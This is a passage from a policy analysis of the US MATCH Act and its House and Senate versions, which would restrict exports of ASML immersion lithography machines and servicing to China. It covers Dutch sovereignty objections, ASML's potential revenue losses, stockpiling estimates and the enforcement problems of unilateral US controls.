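Later in April, Baumgartner proposed a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended and approved it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. The approved wording may differ from the 20 April text described here. In June he offered a similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the annual defence bill.

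| | Version of 2 April | Substitute of 20 April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines | All, whatever their overlay | Apparently all, through a control number | Same as the substitute |
| Sales of listed equipment to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Companies covered at all their fabs | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers and many partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already under American restrictions, and Chinese toolmakers | Same as the substitute |
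| Servicing | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Officials' review of equipment and fabs | Within 60 days | Within 90 days | Within 90 days, in consultation with allies |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| What allies may adopt instead | Other controls with "the same practical effect" | Same | Same |
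| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Same | Same |

The two later texts identify older immersion machines by an American control number, 3B993.f.1, but drop one parameter from its definition. That parameter appears to be the overlay limit. If so, both texts cover every immersion machine, as the first version did. This reading is consistent with Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, which reported that an amendment had removed a ban on one kind of etching tool but kept the countrywide ban on DUV machines.

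Neither later text names Huawei or Hua Hong. A Hua Hong plant that made 7 nm chips would still be covered, because the rules apply to any Chinese-owned fab with advanced production. Hua Hong's older fabs could not buy immersion scanners either, but they could buy ordinary etchers, and having Huawei as a customer would not by itself make them covered facilities under either text. The substitute therefore weakens the restrictions on companies much more than it weakens the ban on scanners.

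The review would leave officials limited discretion over the equipment list. They would have to assess DUV light sources, optics, lasers and several other components. If they left one off the list, they would have to explain the omission to Congress and certify that the government had no information showing that the component belonged there.

The later texts are less clear about servicing. They require a licence to service listed equipment in China but no longer require officials to deny one. But officials would have to report each year that they review servicing applications under "the same standard", and the preceding paragraph in both texts sets a presumption of denial for exports. An administration could cite the "same standard" wording to refuse most applications, or the lack of an instruction to deny licences to approve them.

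The texts also protect American toolmakers, so the bill is about competition between suppliers as well as diversion. Officials could not delay the deadline in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over competitors in allied countries. Under another clause, nothing in the bill directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice.

The June amendment would let officials keep the annual reports and the certification of allies' controls confidential. Confidentiality might make it easier for allies to cooperate, but it could also make it hard for outsiders to learn whether the Netherlands had adopted a countrywide ban or something weaker that American officials had accepted.

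Four senators introduced a separate bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It keeps the 150-day deadline but requires a separate judgment for each ally. Before imposing controls on an ally's exports, officials must certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially undermine American national security. The bill calls a diplomatic agreement the best path and asks officials to consider "positive incentives", but it offers no money or trade concessions.

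Press accounts often describe the first version of the bill. The Tom's Hardware article says the bill names five Chinese companies, and in November IO+ still gave the deadline as 150 days. That deadline is in the first House version and the Senate bill but not in the later House texts.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The annual defence bill is a useful vehicle for the MATCH Act because Congress has passed one every year for the last half century. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the chairmen of three House committees called on 12 November for the act to be included in the defence bill. The last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim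 Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

By then, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in the final defence package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations. These people expected the package to appear within days and said the three bills had changed little. Congress still had to pass the package.

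Eastland reported that the MATCH Act had been changed to require toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines, instead of banning servicing outright. The House substitute had already made that change in April, so negotiators may simply have chosen the House wording over the Senate's. Eastland did not give the final deadline for allies or say which companies are named in the final text.

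ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the bill would make the controls almost impossible for a future president to reverse. They would be harder to reverse than BIS rules, which an administration can rewrite on its own. But every House version of the bill expires after five years, so Congress would have to vote again to keep the ban.

### Dutch licensing and sovereignty

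In November the Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Later that month the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing. The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress in early December, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

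The Dutch government wants to keep deciding each licence application itself. The bill's sponsors can reply that the bill allows this, because allies can meet the deadline with any controls that have the same practical effect as a countrywide ban. The Netherlands could refuse all Chinese-owned buyers of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i without writing a new regulation, as it does for the NXT:2000i. But it would need new rules for servicing and for the many uncontrolled parts that still go to SMIC and other covered companies.

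This reply addresses the form of Dutch licensing more than the objection about sovereignty. Dutch officials could still review each application, but the US government would already have decided the outcome. Under the substitute, US officials would also monitor how allies handle licences. If they found that the Netherlands had materially weakened its controls, including through its licensing practices, they would have to reimpose US controls within 60 days.

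The two governments also disagree about what case-by-case licensing can achieve. A Dutch official can distinguish a maker of car chips from a supplier to Huawei and avoid harming the car-chip maker, but has to trust what the buyer says about its plans. In a summary of the bill for its sponsors, the Senate Democrats say that front companies and subsidiaries have used such gaps to get around restrictions. The public evidence for this is much better for other equipment than for immersion scanners.

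European critics add that the United States is asking ASML to give up sales while Nvidia, the American AI chip maker, sells to China. In November IO+ cited German and Dutch members of the European Parliament who thought this would damage trust in American leadership. They had less reason to complain by December, because another bill in the defence package would stop Nvidia from selling China its more advanced Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, and Nvidia said it had stopped selling the older H200 there. But the company still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

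### What ASML could lose

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+. Applied to ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the first range gives:

0.14 × €32.7 billion = €4.6 billion

0.15 × €32.7 billion = €4.9 billion

That is several times the usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year for servicing in China, so Dassen's figure probably includes lost machine sales too. It would be plausible as an estimate of the whole bill's effect. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and a loss of 14 to 15 percent of total revenue would be nearly three quarters of that. The remaining China revenue could come from dry machines and foreign-owned fabs.

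China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's net sales in 2025 according to Zhang, and 33 percent of revenue according to IO+. The higher figure may cover machines but not servicing. On either figure, China's share is falling without the bill, so a ban from 2027 would cost ASML less than the same ban would have in 2024 or 2025.

The bill's supporters consider it unfair that American toolmakers have given up most of this business while ASML has not. Matching rules would spread the cost more evenly but not reduce it.

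Fabs that make only older chips would bear part of the cost, because they could no longer buy scanners. Their customers might pay more or buy from fabs outside China. Dassen's estimate leaves out these costs and any benefit to the fabs that would win the orders.

### Chinese retaliation

In July the Chinese government denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). IO+ reports that analysts think China might act against European industrial assets. Companies in Europe would then bear much of the cost of an American law, which helps explain why the Dutch government has reasons beyond ASML's revenue to oppose it.

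The threat is credible because China has already traded access to its rare earths for a pause in export controls, in the truce that suspended the affiliates rule. China can also penalise companies that comply with American controls, so ASML would risk punishment whichever government it obeyed.

One reply is that China would gain little by pressing an American president to suspend a statutory ban that only Congress could repeal. But such a ban would also make it harder for the president to end a damaging trade dispute quickly. Under the Senate bill's conditions, officials could at least argue that immediate controls on an ally were not yet necessary. But the House substitute requires them to act unless every ally has complied or has received the one extension.

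The timing adds to the risk because the current suspension of the affiliates rule ends on 10 January 2027. If the MATCH Act became law on 20 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall in mid-May 2027 and a 240-day deadline in mid-August. The two governments would have to decide whether to renew their truce while American officials were pressing allies to adopt the new ban.

### Stockpiles and the deadline

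Chinese chipmakers already have an estimated 343 immersion machines, and some have stockpiled enough for several years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore do little to reduce China's AI chip production at first.

The ban would matter more over time. Suppose that Chinese fabs would otherwise keep buying 89 immersion machines a year, the estimated number of NXT:1980i machines they bought in 2025, and that every machine stays in use. If controls start 240 days after enactment and last until the law expires, the totals after five years are:

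without the ban: 343 + 5 × 89 = 788 machines

with the ban: 343 + (240 ÷ 365) × 89 = 402 machines

The ban would leave China with roughly half as many immersion machines as it would otherwise have. This probably overstates the effect, because ASML expects its Chinese sales to shrink anyway. The estimate also assumes that Chinese fabs don't rush to buy machines before the ban takes effect.

Buyers would probably hurry. The House bill's waiver provision mentions the risk that countries of concern will use a delay to stockpile. At 89 machines a year, China would receive about 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days and 73 in 300 days, the longest period the substitute allows. Moving the deadline from 150 to 240 days would let in another 22 at the normal rate, and more if buyers rushed. By the earlier estimates, SMIC needed only 8 to 23 scanners for 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, so the extra time for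 diplomacy could matter.

The Dutch government could reduce the rush by refusing licences for the NXT:1980i while it negotiates, but it has little reason to do so for a bill it opposes. The United States could offer a longer deadline in exchange. The extension in the House texts already requires officials to describe what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

Supporters mainly want to address stockpiles by restricting servicing. IO+ calls servicing the critical lever, because new sales bans come too late for machines already delivered. The effect depends on how well Chinese engineers could maintain the machines without ASML, which experts dispute. It now also depends on how American officials would use the discretion to approve servicing that the reported final text would give them. They could allow it at an ordinary 28 nm fab and refuse it at SMIC South, but would then have to find out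 what each fab makes.

### Chinese-made machines

According to Zhang, Dassen argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. A fab that can't buy an NXT:1980i has a strong reason to try a Chinese scanner, even one that is slower and breaks down more often. The Chinese toolmaker would then earn money from the orders and learn from faults that appear only in production.

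China was already trying to build its own immersion machines before lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act. SMIC began testing one made by Yuliangsheng seven months before the bill's introduction, though earlier controls may have encouraged the project. By July 2026 there were reports that China had begun producing immersion machines. Neither development is evidence of diversion, because a Chinese company made the machines in China and no foreign government had to approve their sale to a Chinese fab.

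The *Financial Times* has reported that China's own scanner uses Zeiss lenses. If a foreign supplier sent a controlled lens to a Chinese toolmaker without the required licence, that would be diversion. It probably would not be diversion if the lens needed no licence or came from an old machine that a fab owned.

The MATCH Act is partly a response to this problem. All the House versions treat Chinese toolmakers' facilities like advanced fabs, so exporters could not normally supply them with parts. The later versions also require officials to consider listing light sources and optics, the two areas where China's DUV machines lag furthest. The bill would give Chinese scanner makers more customers but make their machines harder to build. Which effect would be larger depends on how soon China can replace the foreign parts, and nobody has published good evidence on that.

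A ban could speed up Chinese development without giving China more scanners. Suppose a ban lets Chinese toolmakers supply 89 machines a year three years sooner than they otherwise would. Without the ban, Chinese fabs could have bought those 89 machines a year from ASML. China would have more machines only if domestic production exceeded what its fabs would have bought from foreign and Chinese suppliers combined without the ban. ASML could still suffer a lasting loss, because it would face a stronger competitor, perhaps outside China too.

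Good Chinese lithography machines would also reduce foreign governments' ability to restrict chipmaking in China. A Chinese scanner comes with no Dutch licence condition, no ASML delivery record and no visits from foreign engineers. If Huawei's suppliers used such machines, diversion could fall to zero while AI chip production rose. A fall in diversion would therefore not by itself show that the ban was limiting China's production of AI chips.

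The Senate bill sensibly treats China as able to replace a foreign machine if advanced chipmakers outside China would be willing to use the Chinese machine instead of the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. No published evidence suggests that Yuliangsheng's scanner would pass this test, since its overlay and throughput remain unknown. Even if it did, the House bill's ban would remain, because its minimum list includes immersion machines regardless of what China makes.

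### If the United States acts without its allies

If the Netherlands missed the deadline and got no extension, the House substitute would require the US Commerce Department to apply the countrywide ban to machines exported from the Netherlands. The department could remove the country's current exemption, one of 33 such national exemptions, and use the foreign direct product rule. It could also control parts from the United States, for example by letting Cymer export its light sources only if ASML agreed not to put them in scanners for China.

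ASML would probably obey the American rules. It depends on American parts and customers, and a serious breach could cost it far more than losing its Chinese sales would. American officials would also have to send its chief executive a letter setting out the rules and penalties, so the company could not easily claim later to have misunderstood them. Most direct sales of new machines to China would then stop even if the Dutch government disagreed, and fewer permitted buyers would receive scanners that they could pass on.

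A unilateral rule could also cover some cases that Dutch law can't easily reach. American jurisdiction over a machine can continue after its first sale, so the rule could apply to a used scanner that a fab in Taiwan sells to China. The substitute also suggests wider use of General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to service a controlled item they know was exported or moved illegally. That could make it an offence for ASML to repair a diverted scanner, even if Dutch law allowed the repair.

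Enforcement would be the weakness. Dutch customs officers would have no duty to stop a shipment that broke only an American rule. ASML keeps its delivery and service records mainly in the Netherlands. The Dutch government could order the company to produce them, but if angered it might refuse to help American investigators. BIS could still demand records from ASML's American subsidiaries and question its American staff, but it would have more trouble tracing a machine through a dealer in a third country without help from European officials.

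The two governments might disagree on what counts as diversion. If Dutch officials licensed an NXT:1980i for a 28 nm fab and ASML shipped it, the sale would be legal under Dutch law but illegal under US law. If the machine later moved to SMIC, both governments might object, but the Dutch would be investigating a broken commitment about its use, while the Americans would be investigating the original export.

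Smuggling would probably be easier too. In the earlier calculation, with two smuggled machines, a ban reduced diversion only if lawful buyers would have passed on more than 2.2 percent of their 90 machines. If poor cooperation allowed six machines through instead, that break-even rate would rise to:

6 ÷ 90 = 6.7 percent

The figure of six is hypothetical, and the true number could be lower because scanners are very large and need experts to install them. A unilateral ban could still reduce diversion if lawful buyers would otherwise have diverted 10% of their machines. But if they would have diverted only 5%, the ban could increase diversion and leave American officials with less Dutch help in finding the diverted scanners.
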